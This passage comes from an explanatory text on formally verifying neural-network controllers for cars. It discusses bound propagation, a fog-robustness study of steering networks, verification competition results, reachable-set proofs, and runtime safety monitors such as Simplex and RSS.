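with α between 0 and 1. CROWN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit in the last layer with one of its lines, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight, then does the same for the layer before, until it has a linear formula in the network's inputs. Finding the largest value of such a formula over a range of inputs is easy. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that the same approach works for other building blocks, such as sines and cosines, as long as each has linear bounds.

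CROWN is sound because the true output always stays within the bounds. It isn't complete, because the bounds may be too wide to prove a true property. Each pair of lines leaves some slack, which widens the ranges in the next layer and leaves more units there undecided. Wider input sets also leave more units undecided.

Programs tighten the bounds with the two remedies from the steering example. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of the original algorithm, adjusts the slopes α to get the tightest bound it can. If that isn't enough, it splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part, dropping any part where the bounds prove the property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a French program, PyRAT, that splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones, because larger networks can have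 too many inputs to split each one. A colour image of 84 by 28 pixels, for example, contains 7,056 numbers.

### Which images to cover

A proof about a camera network also needs a set X of images. Usually, X contains every image made by changing each pixel of one photograph independently by up to some small amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness range. This set is convenient for the mathematics and useful against someone who tampers with images, but it is a poor model of changes in weather and lighting. Nightfall might darken a patch of sky from 0.8 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a set that allows changes of only 1/255 from a daytime photograph contains no night images.

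Enlarging the set doesn't help. If every pixel can change by 0.7, the set contains the night image, but also images of random static and images in which the road bends the other way. No single steering command is right for all of them, so a good network would fail the test too. Estornell and colleagues make a similar point about turning the camera slightly, which can change every pixel even though only the angle has changed.

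Ghalan and colleagues therefore described fog, darkness and low sun with a single number. They rendered each view twice in the CARLA simulator from exactly the same position, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog, and blended the two:

image(k) = clear + k × (foggy − clear)

At k = 0 the image is clear, and at k = 1 the fog has its full strength. The verifier then has one unknown to deal with instead of thousands, and it can cut the range of k into pieces, just as the range of x was cut in the steering example. (Other ways to describe what a camera may see belong with the methods for verifying camera-based controllers.)

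### Steering networks in simulated fog

Ghalan and colleagues tested networks on two simulated roads, a highway loop and an urban main road with sharper bends. The car drove at a constant 20 mph while the network used a front camera to steer, five times a second. The team first trained a large "teacher" network to imitate a conventional path-following program. Whenever the teacher strayed during practice drives, the program supplied a correction, which the team added to the training data. The team then used the teacher to train smaller "student" networks, and verified only the students because computing bounds takes more computation for larger networks.

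Each road had two students, one trained only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The highway students had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The urban students had 50,944 and 101,888 because they needed larger images to drive well enough. The team found that widening a student was better than deepening it, because extra layers made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider for the same number of units.

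The specification comes from the width of the lane. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car, a Tesla Model 3, is 2.164 metres wide with its mirrors, so a centred car can move (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres either way before it leaves the lane. A constant steering error e, in radians, moves the car sideways by

y = v²T²e / (2L)

after T seconds, where v is the speed and L = 3.005 metres is the distance between the axles. With v = 8.94 m/s and T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 metres. The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, which makes the tolerance 0.0120.

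At each of many points along the lap (133 on the urban road), the verifier split the range of k into 16 pieces and bounded how far the blended image could move the steering from the network's command for the clear image. The team then averaged the deviations over the lap and required the average to stay within 0.0120, whatever the strength of the fog at each point. They had first tried a limit on the single worst image, but it rejected networks that drove well.

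They also drove every network in every condition at full strength, for three laps. The results were as follows, leaving out clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane; proved | left lane; not proved | left lane; not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | stayed in lane; proved | stayed in lane; proved | stayed in lane; proved |
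| Urban road, clear only | left lane; not proved | left lane; not proved | left lane; not proved |
| Urban road, all conditions | stayed in lane; not proved | stayed in lane; not proved | stayed in lane; proved |

The proof and the driving results agree in ten of the twelve cases. No network that passed the proof left its lane, although one came very close. On the urban road in low sun, the network trained in all conditions strayed by 2.19 feet, which rounds to the full 0.668-metre margin.

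In the two cases that disagree, the proof failed because it allows the fog or darkness to vary from point to point. No constant strength pushed the average past the tolerance, but the team found varying patterns that pushed it to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These patterns are real counterexamples to the specification, so a tighter bound wouldn't have helped. They are unlikely on a real road, because the points are only about 14 metres apart and the fog would have to change at each one in whichever way pushes the steering further to the same side.

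Each proof covers all strengths of fog and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Driving the same case in the simulator took about as long but covered only one strength.

### Half-strength fog

The urban network trained only in clear conditions had its worst deviations at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. In full fog its average deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance, which would have passed, but at a strength of 0.41 it was 1.01, just over the limit. In low sun the average was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that a check at full strength alone would have approved this network for both conditions.

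The driving doesn't confirm this explanation. The car drove only at full strength, where the average deviation was acceptable, and it left its lane on every lap. A large deviation at a strength of 0.41 can't explain a failure in full fog. The proof's verdict was correct, but in both conditions the test on averages missed a failure at the strength the team drove. One possible reason is that the car drives in a closed loop, so once it drifts, the camera records images from positions that the proof didn't include. Proving where the car can go over time requires reachability analysis, a different kind of calculation.

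The averaging is a likely reason too. Suppose the steering is off by ten times the tolerance at ten neighbouring points on the urban road and perfect at the other 123. The average error is 100/133, or 0.75 of the tolerance, so the network passes. By the study's formula, an error of ten times the tolerance takes the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds, and the points are 1.6 seconds apart. Errors to the left and right also cancel in the average, even if they occur on different bends. Averaging over a few seconds of driving might be a reasonable compromise between averaging over the whole lap and judging the network by its single worst image.

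The fog result also depends on the reaction time T. The team chose T from the steering deviation at which cars began to leave the lane in the highway laps, then used the same value for the urban road. They report that the highway conclusions would hold over a wide range of T, but the deviation of 1.01 for half-strength fog is too close to the limit for that. The tolerance is proportional to 1/T², so reducing T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would raise the tolerance by about 2% and bring half-strength fog within the limit. The low sun result is much less sensitive to T.

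A blend at 0.41 is also a doubtful match for thinner fog, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Suppose that in full fog a lane marking 20 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast and one 60 metres away keeps 5%, as a standard formula for fog would predict for one particular density. The blend would keep 74% of the near marking's contrast and 61% of the far one's. Real fog thin enough to leave 74% at 20 metres would leave only 41% at 60 metres, so the blend makes the far road too clear. CARLA can render thinner fog directly, which would have been a useful check, but the team left tests of driving at intermediate strengths for later work.

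The study used one simulator and one low speed, and steering was the only learned command. The deviations are relative to the network's own steering in clear conditions, so the proof can't rule out that the network already steers badly on a clear day. The study has to rely on the clear laps for that. Even so, it is an unusually direct test of the fourth premise on a driving task. It shows that a verifier can cover a continuous range of conditions for a network that drives from camera images, but it is much weaker evidence that the proved property keeps the car in its lane.

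### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their programs in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs, up from seven the year before. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Programs earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

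α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The ACAS Xu networks are now easy. Three programs settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of just under two minutes for each, where Reluplex had sometimes needed days. Four programs also settled all 100 questions that the organisers had built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, so even problems from a family that is hard in the worst case can be manageable at that size.

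Some of the questions concern driving:

- Three networks that recognise German traffic signs had 45 questions. No program proved any of them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. Yet two of the networks classify more than 95% of ordinary test images correctly.
- A cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, had 72 questions. Each asked whether the network would still detect the same object in an image after small changes to the pixels. The best program proved 66. These proofs apply to particular images, and none of them shows that the network detects every pedestrian.
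- An adaptive cruise control network had 50 questions, and α,β-CROWN answered all of them, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples.

In the cruise control results, two other programs found 17 counterexamples, so at least one question must have both a proof and a counterexample that the judges accepted. The rules allow this when a network's output breaks the limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001. The counterexample then earns full points but doesn't count against a program that reported a proof.

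Such cases arise because computers round numbers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that networks usually run with limited precision, while many verifiers treat the arithmetic as exact. VNN-LIB is the language in which users state a property for a verifier, and its first version did not let them specify which kind of number they meant. Version 2.0 does, and it also allows properties that involve several networks or multiply one quantity by another. A following-distance rule needs such multiplication because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. A proof about exact numbers might still fail for the rounded ones in a car, although a sensible safety margin would absorb most such errors.

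Faulty verifiers are a greater worry. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, though the count includes answers that lacked a valid counterexample. Some wrong answers may also have gone unnoticed. The verifier ACT, which gave ten wrong answers on other questions, reported proofs for all 200 questions about a pair of image classifiers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers of those questions had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the judges would have had little chance of catching a false proof. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. This seems essential for safety-critical networks, because otherwise engineers have to take the verifier's answer on trust.

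### Network size

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million adjustable numbers, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties about it. ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 adjustable numbers. The difficulty of verification depends more on the set of inputs than on the size of the network, so this result does not show that verification has become 10,000 times more powerful. Some of the VGG-16 properties involve changing a single pixel in a photograph, so most of the network's units barely respond and the program has few to split. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, so many more units can switch on or off.

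Training a network to make proofs easier also makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained so that its answers would provably stay the same under brightness changes of 8/255 in every pixel. It classified 57% of ordinary test images correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35%. A perception network with such low accuracy would be of no use in a car, even if many of its answers came with a proof.

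Carmakers seldom publish the size of the networks they deploy, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but the verified driving networks are clearly much smaller than those on the road. The highway student networks in the fog study take 7,056 numbers per image as input. A single camera image at the simulator's recording resolution of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 920,000 numbers, and a self-driving car combines images from several cameras, often with earlier images and data from other sensors. Even the study's teacher network, which has about 107,000 ReLUs and is in the same class as NVIDIA's 2016 steering network, was not verified.

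Many recent driving models use transformers, the design behind language models. Transformers multiply quantities inside the network together, so they need looser bounds than ReLUs do. The two image classifiers on which ACT and α,β-CROWN disagreed are transformers. They have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 adjustable numbers, fewer than a third as many as the 2016 steering network. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For pixel changes of 1/255, the competition winner still left 77 of the 200 questions about them unanswered.

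## Proving that a car stays safe under a neural controller

The proofs about steering in fog covered what a network outputs at fixed points on the road, but not what happens when the car drifts from them. To complete the fourth premise, a proof has to cover the closed loop of controller and car. Researchers have done this mostly for controllers that take in a few measured quantities, such as speed and distance, or a few dozen lidar distances.

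### Reachable sets

The reachable set at a given time contains every state the car could be in at that time, given the starting states and disturbances the engineer allows. The car is safe over a period if no reachable set in that period contains an unsafe state. Xiang and Johnson explain that nobody can compute these sets exactly for most systems, so programs compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. The proof succeeds if the larger set contains no unsafe state. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the car might never reach the unsafe states in that set.

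The simplest method alternates between the network and the car. The program bounds the network's command over all the states the car might be in now, works out where commands in that range could take the car, and uses the result as the next set of states. The estimate can grow quickly even when the car is perfectly well behaved. Suppose x is the car's distance from the middle of its lane in metres, the command is u = −x, and each step moves the car to

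x + 0.1u

The new position is 0.9x, so a car that starts within 10 cm of the middle is within 1.2 cm of it after 20 steps. Suppose instead that the program treats x and u as independent. Both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the new position could be as far out as 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11. Each step widens the estimate by a factor of 1.1, and after 20 steps it extends 67.3 cm either way. The car in the fog study had a margin of 66.8 cm, so the program would narrowly fail to prove that this car stays in its lane.

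The estimate grows because it allows for a car that is left of the middle and steers further left, which this controller never does. Interval arithmetic had the same weakness inside a single network, and linear bounds solve the problem here too. Suppose bound propagation shows that a network's command always lies within 0.2 of −x. If the car is at most r metres from the middle, it is at most 0.9r + 0.02 metres away after the next step. A car that starts within 0.2 metres of the middle therefore stays within 0.2 metres.

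Estimates also grow because of the shapes that programs use to store them. A box with sides parallel to the axes is easy to compute with, but if a square set of states rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight such rotations, with a new box drawn around the last one each time, the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square. Some programs use shapes that can rotate, which takes more computation. Many also split the starting states into small pieces and follow each piece separately.

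### A network as a differential equation

Engineers already had programs for computing the reachable sets of machines described by differential equations. Verisig, the tool by Ivanov and colleagues, rewrites a neural network as such a machine so that these programs can analyse it together with the car. It works for networks whose units use a smooth function, such as the sigmoid, instead of the ReLU:

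σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The slope of the sigmoid at any point is σ(1 − σ). For a fixed input x, let g(t) = σ(tx), where t is an artificial time. At t = 0, g is 0.5 for every x. It then changes at the rate

dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g)

and at t = 1 it equals σ(x). For x = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Finding the unit's output is now the same kind of problem as finding where a moving object will be after one second.

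All the units in a layer run at once. When the artificial clock reaches 1, the program calculates the weighted sums for the next layer, resets the clock to 0 and every g to 0.5, and runs again. Engineers call a system that combines continuous change with sudden switches like these a hybrid system. The model of the car is also one, so Verisig joins the two and passes the combined system to an existing program, Flow*, which computes the reachable set.

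In the exercise with the underpowered car, Ivanov and colleagues split the possible starting positions into 13 intervals. For 12 of them, they proved that the car gets up the hill with a score of at least 90. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. The proof failed on the last interval, where they found a starting position from which the car scored only 88.

### A racing car in a hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried Verisig on a problem closer to driving, steering the F1/10, a small racing car with about 45 cm between its axles. The car can reach 40 mph, but in the study it ran at constant throttle and no faster than about 5 mph. Ten times a second, a neural network used lidar distances to choose a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units each. The team trained them by trial and error in simulation,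 rewarding every step without a crash and penalising sharp steering, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

The proof needs a formula for what the lidar would measure from every position. In a hallway with flat walls, a ray that points at an angle a away from the nearest point of a wall d metres away measures

d / cos a

If a ray points straight at a wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the measured distance by less than a millimetre. If the ray is already 75 degrees off, turning one degree further changes it by 27 cm. A small uncertainty about the car's heading can therefore become a large uncertainty about the network's inputs. Near a corner, the verification program may also be unable to determine which wall a ray hits, so it has to follow each possibility separately. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

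The car started anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide in the middle of the hallway and drove for seven seconds, around a right-angle turn and about halfway along the next hallway. The team wanted to prove that the car never came within 30 cm of a wall. They cut the strip into pieces half a centimetre wide, or narrower if the estimates grew too large. With 21 lidar rays, they proved this for seven of twelve networks. Four proofs didn't finish, and the software crashed on the remaining network.

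Each piece took between one and two and a half hours on average, so a complete proof of seven seconds of driving took between about 42 and 115 hours of processor time. With 41 rays and the smaller network, two of the 100 pieces still hadn't finished after 24 hours. The team got no proof with 61 rays, and a full scan from this lidar has 1,081. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time and the model of the car and its lidar for most of the rest, so a faster network verifier alone would not have helped much.

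The team then ran each of the twelve networks on the real car, ten times in a hallway where they had covered most of the reflective surfaces and ten times in the unmodified hallway. Adding up their results gives the following counts of runs in which the car didn't hit a wall:

| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
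| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Six trained with the DDPG algorithm | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Six trained with the newer TD3 algorithm | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

One of the networks with a safety proof crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. The crashes don't contradict the proof, because it assumes that every lidar ray returns the true distance to the wall. When a surface reflects a ray away, the lidar detects nothing there. The team got similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner, but they couldn't train a network to handle the missing rays.

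Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a proof correlates strongly with safe driving where the surroundings resemble the model. Their counts support this only weakly, because the networks without a proof did almost as well in the covered hallway. That isn't very surprising, since a network can be safe even if its proof fails or runs out of time. The training algorithm made much more difference in the unmodified hallway. The difficulty of the proof may also be informative. The five networks that Verisig could handle in half-centimetre pieces were safe there in 45 of 50 runs, while the two that needed narrower pieces were safe in only 2 of 20. But all five were trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training algorithm from that of proof difficulty.

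### What current programs can prove

Researchers have compared programs for closed-loop proofs every year since 2019 in a competition called ARCH-COMP. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four programs and 12 benchmark systems, including pendulums, aircraft and a quadrotor. CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich, settled 21 of 23 questions about these systems, with 14 proofs and seven counterexamples, and usually took less than ten seconds. For one proof, its team had to shrink the range of starting states.

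Two of the benchmarks are simple models of road vehicles. In one, a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units steers a car and controls its speed. CORA took eight seconds to prove that the car reaches a small target area within ten seconds of driving, from any starting position in a square 5 cm across.

The other is adaptive cruise control. A network with five layers of 20 units takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Both cars are travelling at about 30 m/s when the one in front starts to slow down. CORA proved in about three seconds that for the next five seconds, the distance in metres stays above

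10 + 1.4v

where v is the speed of the car behind.

This proof is correct, but it is weak evidence that the network drives well. The cars start at least 79 metres apart, the rule requires about 52, and the front car slows by only about 2 m/s every second. A following car that simply held its speed would still be 67 metres behind after five seconds. It would break the rule about 1.6 seconds later, when the proof no longer applies.

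The way a network is trained can greatly affect how long a proof takes. In a benchmark where a robot must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the usual way and just over two seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, the simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's estimate of the reachable set grew so fast that it could not prove anything.

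Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, try to limit this growth with a program called CLIPPER. It treats the network and the car's motion over many steps as one large calculation, so it can track how each quantity depends on earlier ones. When the bounds are too wide, it splits either the range of a state or one of the network's units, whichever it estimates will help more. On 12 problems from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time steps, CLIPPER produced a result for ten and CORA for eight. CORA was faster on the steered car, probably because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, which fit badly when the car turns. Akinwande and colleagues still consider scale the main obstacle, and write that the best programs don't yet handle the networks and dynamics of practical autonomous systems.

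Reachable sets also ignore how likely each state is. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, point out that a single, extremely improbable route to an unsafe state makes the whole system count as unsafe. On a road there is nearly always such a route, because another driver could swerve across the line. They divide the possible states into small cells and use a network verifier to find every action the network might choose somewhere in each cell. They can then calculate an upper limit on the probability of ending up in an unsafe state:

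P(c) = max over actions a of Σ T(c′ | c, a) · P(c′)

Here c is a cell, T is the probability of moving from c to another cell c′ after action a, and P is 1 for every cell that overlaps the unsafe states. The method was tested on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Using it for driving would require good estimates of how often other people swerve or brake hard.

### Guarantees without a time limit

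A proof about reachable sets normally covers only a fixed number of seconds. To cover a trip of any length, an engineer can look for an invariant, which is a set of states that the car never leaves once it is inside. The engineer needs to check only that every allowed single step from inside the set ends inside it, because the car then stays there forever. The 20 cm limit in the lane example is an invariant.

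Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a very simple car. The car moves along a line, its position p must stay above zero, and its controller can set any velocity v with immediate effect. The controller makes a new choice at least every T seconds. The car is safe if every choice satisfies

p + Tv > 0

The left side is where the car would be after T seconds. Until then it is somewhere between p and p + Tv, which are both positive. The next choice therefore also starts from a positive position, so the same argument applies. If T is half a second and the car is at 3 metres, it may move backwards at any speed below 6 m/s. If it chooses 5 m/s, it could be at 0.5 metres when it next chooses, and its backward speed must then be below 1 m/s.

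KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, can check this argument. The proof covers every controller that respects the condition. To show that a particular network f is safe, an engineer has to prove that p + T·f(p) > 0 for every positive p. This property depends on the network alone and concerns one output rather than an endless drive, so it is the kind that ordinary network verifiers can check.

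For more complicated cars, researchers often describe the edge of the invariant with a barrier function B. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and wherever B is exactly zero, the car's motion must make it increase:

dB/dt = Σ (∂B/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dt) > 0

The xᵢ are the car's state variables. For a car that moves back towards the middle of its lane at the rate dx/dt = −x, we can use B = 0.668² − x². At the edge of the margin, B is zero and rises at a rate of 2x², or about 0.9, so the car moves back inside.

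Finding a barrier function for a realistic car is hard, so some researchers train a second neural network to serve as one. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, did this for neural controllers that keep a car on a path. They collected safe states from successful laps, generated unsafe states around them, and trained the barrier network to tell the two apart and to output values that increase as the car moves. They then certified the barrier condition on 99% of the boundary for a basic car model, 86% for a model that lets the tyres slip sideways, and 91% in a detailed racing simulator.

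These percentages are not probabilities of staying safe, because a car can leave the safe set through the remaining gaps, and a controller might steer it towards one on every lap. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete barrier does not guarantee safety, and suggest using the known gaps to warn a human driver in advance.

### Two highway networks

Prebet and colleagues applied their method to a challenge problem about highway driving. Their model has a controlled car and one other car in a single straight lane. The other car may accelerate or brake at any moment, within physical limits. The controlled car reacts at least every T seconds, and its brakes may sometimes be weaker than the other car's.

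When the controlled car is behind, the proof rests on the following-distance rule, extended to cover acceleration. If the car accelerates at a for T seconds before it can brake, the gap has to be greater than

v₁T + aT²/2 + (v₁ + aT)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

As before, v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, b₁ is the weakest braking the rear car can count on, and b₂ is the hardest the front car can brake. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, b₁ and b₂ are both 5 m/s², and the reaction time T is one second. Holding speed is safe if the gap is more than 30 metres, while accelerating at 5 m/s² requires more than 65 metres. The team used KeYmaera X to prove that a car obeying the full set of conditions never hits the car in front, however long the trip lasts. The proof holds for any speeds, braking strengths and reaction time that fit the model's assumptions.

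The team then checked neural networks against these conditions. Each network scored three actions (brake, hold speed or accelerate), and the car took the highest-scoring one. To verify a network, the team had to show that it chooses a permitted action in every state from which the car can still avoid a crash. Most verifiers can't handle conditions with squared speeds, so the team used its own program, NCubeV.

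The team couldn't use the networks supplied with the challenge because the simulator's "brake" command didn't match the written specification. It lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond by accelerating to 15 m/s. The team trained a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

The new network drove well in the simulator, but NCubeV found 14,917 regions of states in which it chose an unsafe action. When the simulator started from examples in those regions, the car had 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which it could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop. In a separate test, the team started 1,000 runs from states in which a crash was avoidable and made the car in front brake hard, and the car driven by the network crashed in 996 of them.

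Prebet and colleagues trace this to the simulator. Its other cars follow a formula designed for studying traffic jams and rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. The simulator also always gave the network's car full braking power, although the specification allowed for weaker brakes.

For the second network, the team started most training runs from states in which a crash was avoidable and made sudden emergency stops common. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 units to make verification easier, and assumed equal, constant braking power. The network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. But NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions in under two hours, and examples from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

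This strongly supports the fourth premise, because the verifier found thousands of crashes that a reasonable test had missed. But the counts don't show how often the network would crash, since NCubeV searches for failures wherever they are. A thousand random runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.3% for starting states like those in the test. The totals for the two networks aren't comparable, because the second check covered up to five cars and assumed different brakes. The study proved a rule for safe driving, but neither network passed, so it did not produce a verified neural controller.

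Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the car crashed even when the team replaced the network's command with full braking. These crashes came from errors in the simulator, which calculates the cars' motion in small time steps. If a simulator takes ten steps a second and uses the speed at the start of each step, a car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after 41 metres instead of the correct 40. With 100 steps a second, the error shrinks to 10 cm. When the team used finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

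Prebet and colleagues treated the mathematical model as correct and the simulator as wrong, and the written specification supports that choice on the meaning of "brake". They admit that the choice won't always be so clear. A real highway might differ from both, for example with a bend or a third car that cuts in.

### Checking commands during driving

An alternative is to check the network's commands while the car drives, without proving the network itself safe. This runtime monitor can use the same formulas. In the simplest version, a program checks each command against the proved condition and switches to a fallback controller if the command fails. When the car is following another on a straight road, the fallback is to brake. Engineers have long used this design, known as the Simplex architecture, to combine a capable but untrusted controller with a simple one that they have verified.

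Shielding interferes less with the network than the simple monitor does. The shield removes unsafe actions from the list and picks the remaining action that the network scores highest. If accelerating is unsafe, the car might hold its speed, whereas the simple monitor would make it brake. Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that the network learns only from permitted actions.

Prebet and colleagues tried both methods on the first highway network, which had crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs behind a braking car. It had no crashes with either method, and its average driving score rose from 5.4 to 16.5, close to the 17.6 it scored in ordinary traffic without either method.

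A monitor's advantage is greatest for large networks. The second highway network had only 32 hidden units, and the time to verify such networks grows exponentially with their size. The monitor's calculation uses one gap, two speeds and one command, so it takes the same time whether the network has 32 units or a billion. Developers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof. An end-to-end model that takes in camera images is no harder to monitor if the car also measures the gap.

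A monitor can replace an unsafe command only if a safe one exists. Stopping is a poor fallback on a railway crossing, and a controller that keeps choosing bad commands may make the car brake repeatedly. Prebet and colleagues argue that proving the network safe in advance is useful where there is no obvious fallback, and for finding faults even if the car will have a monitor.

The best-known set of rules for such a monitor in cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the Israeli company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It defines safe distances to the front and side, and a proper response when the car gets closer than that. Other rules cover right of way and places where parked cars or buildings block the view. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. For example, a car waiting at a red light obeys the rules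 even if another car hits it from behind.

The safe following distance in RSS is essentially the highway formula, where *a* is the hardest the car could accelerate before it responds. The result depends heavily on the braking that engineers assume. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car takes one second to respond and could accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that second, and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². If engineers assume the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² at least, it needs a gap of 66 metres, about the two-second gap that drivers learn to keep. If they assume only 4 m/s², it needs 111 metres, and in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into the space.

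A program can also calculate reachable sets during the drive. Before the car carries out a command, the program estimates all the places that the car and nearby vehicles could occupy over the next few seconds. It accepts the command if the car's area doesn't overlap any other vehicle's. This method works in traffic that a fixed formula doesn't cover, but the calculation has to be fast, and the areas soon become very large. If another car may brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², its possible positions span 5.5 metres after one second and about 50 after three. A program that has to avoid the whole span may reject every available command.

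Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, explain that precise methods are too slow for complicated traffic and that faster approximations make the car too cautious. They train a neural network on examples from a conventional program to predict the reachable sets. This speeds up the check but weakens the guarantee, because the monitor may approve a command that leads to a crash if the predicted set is too small. Somebody would therefore have to prove a limit on the new network's errors.

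Another way to save time is to check a barrier function only where the car is about to go. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) note that checking 100 points along each of six dimensions of a car's state would take a trillion (100⁶) points, whereas 100 might be enough along the single path the car follows. Their monitor estimates the region the system could reach in the near future and verifies the barrier there. It has to finish each check before the next observation arrives and look far enough ahead to leave time for a fallback, such as stopping. They tested it on a simulated satellite approaching another object, where a safe response may be easier to find than in traffic.

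### What the monitor measures

The main objection to runtime monitors is that they rely on perception too. If perception overestimates the gap to the car in front, the monitor applies its proved formula to the wrong distance. In the unmodified hallway, a monitor using the same lidar as the racing car's network would also have received readings that showed open space where there was a wall.

Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. Fan and colleagues represent each measured quantity as a range, so the reachable sets include every value within the error. In the highway example, a car holding its speed needs a gap of more than 30 metres. If the measured gap can be wrong by up to 5 metres, the monitor should require a measured gap of more than 35 metres. It should also add a margin for errors in the two speeds.

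An allowance for error in the measured distance does not help when perception misses a pedestrian completely, because the monitor has no distance to adjust. Giving the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar, would help if that sensor and the main system rarely miss the same person. But the sensor would need software to decide which of its signals represent people, and that software might be another neural network.

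The objection applies equally to a verified controller, since the proofs for the racing car and the highway car also assume correct measurements. It is therefore no reason to prefer a verified controller to a monitored one. Both need a perception contract and evidence that the perception system meets it.

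## Extending proofs to controllers that use cameras

The fifth premise is that what researchers prove about a model of the car carries over to the real car. It is hardest to defend for cars that drive by camera. A proof about the closed loop follows the car from one state to the next, so it has to cover whatever the network receives in each state. If the network takes in speed and distance, the state already contains its inputs. If it takes in images, someone has to work out which images the camera could record from each position. One turn of the loop has four steps:

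image = c(s, e)
estimate = h(image)
command = g(estimate)
next state = f(s, command)

Here s is the car's true state, and e stands for everything else that affects the picture, such as the light, the weather and the road surface. Engineers have formulas for the controller g and the car's motion f, and they know every weight in the perception network h. But nobody has a complete formula for the camera's view, c, because it would have to include the shape and color of every object in sight, every reflection, and every raindrop on the lens. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, point out that engineers may not know all the factors in e. They conclude that trying to prove anything mathematically about c makes no sense.

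Researchers therefore replace the camera, or the camera and the network together, with a stand-in that they can analyze. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, survey the options, which fall into five main groups:

| Approach | Stand-in for the camera | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probabilities | A table of how often the network mistakes one state for another | A probability of reaching an unsafe state | The test images are a fair sample of those the camera will record |
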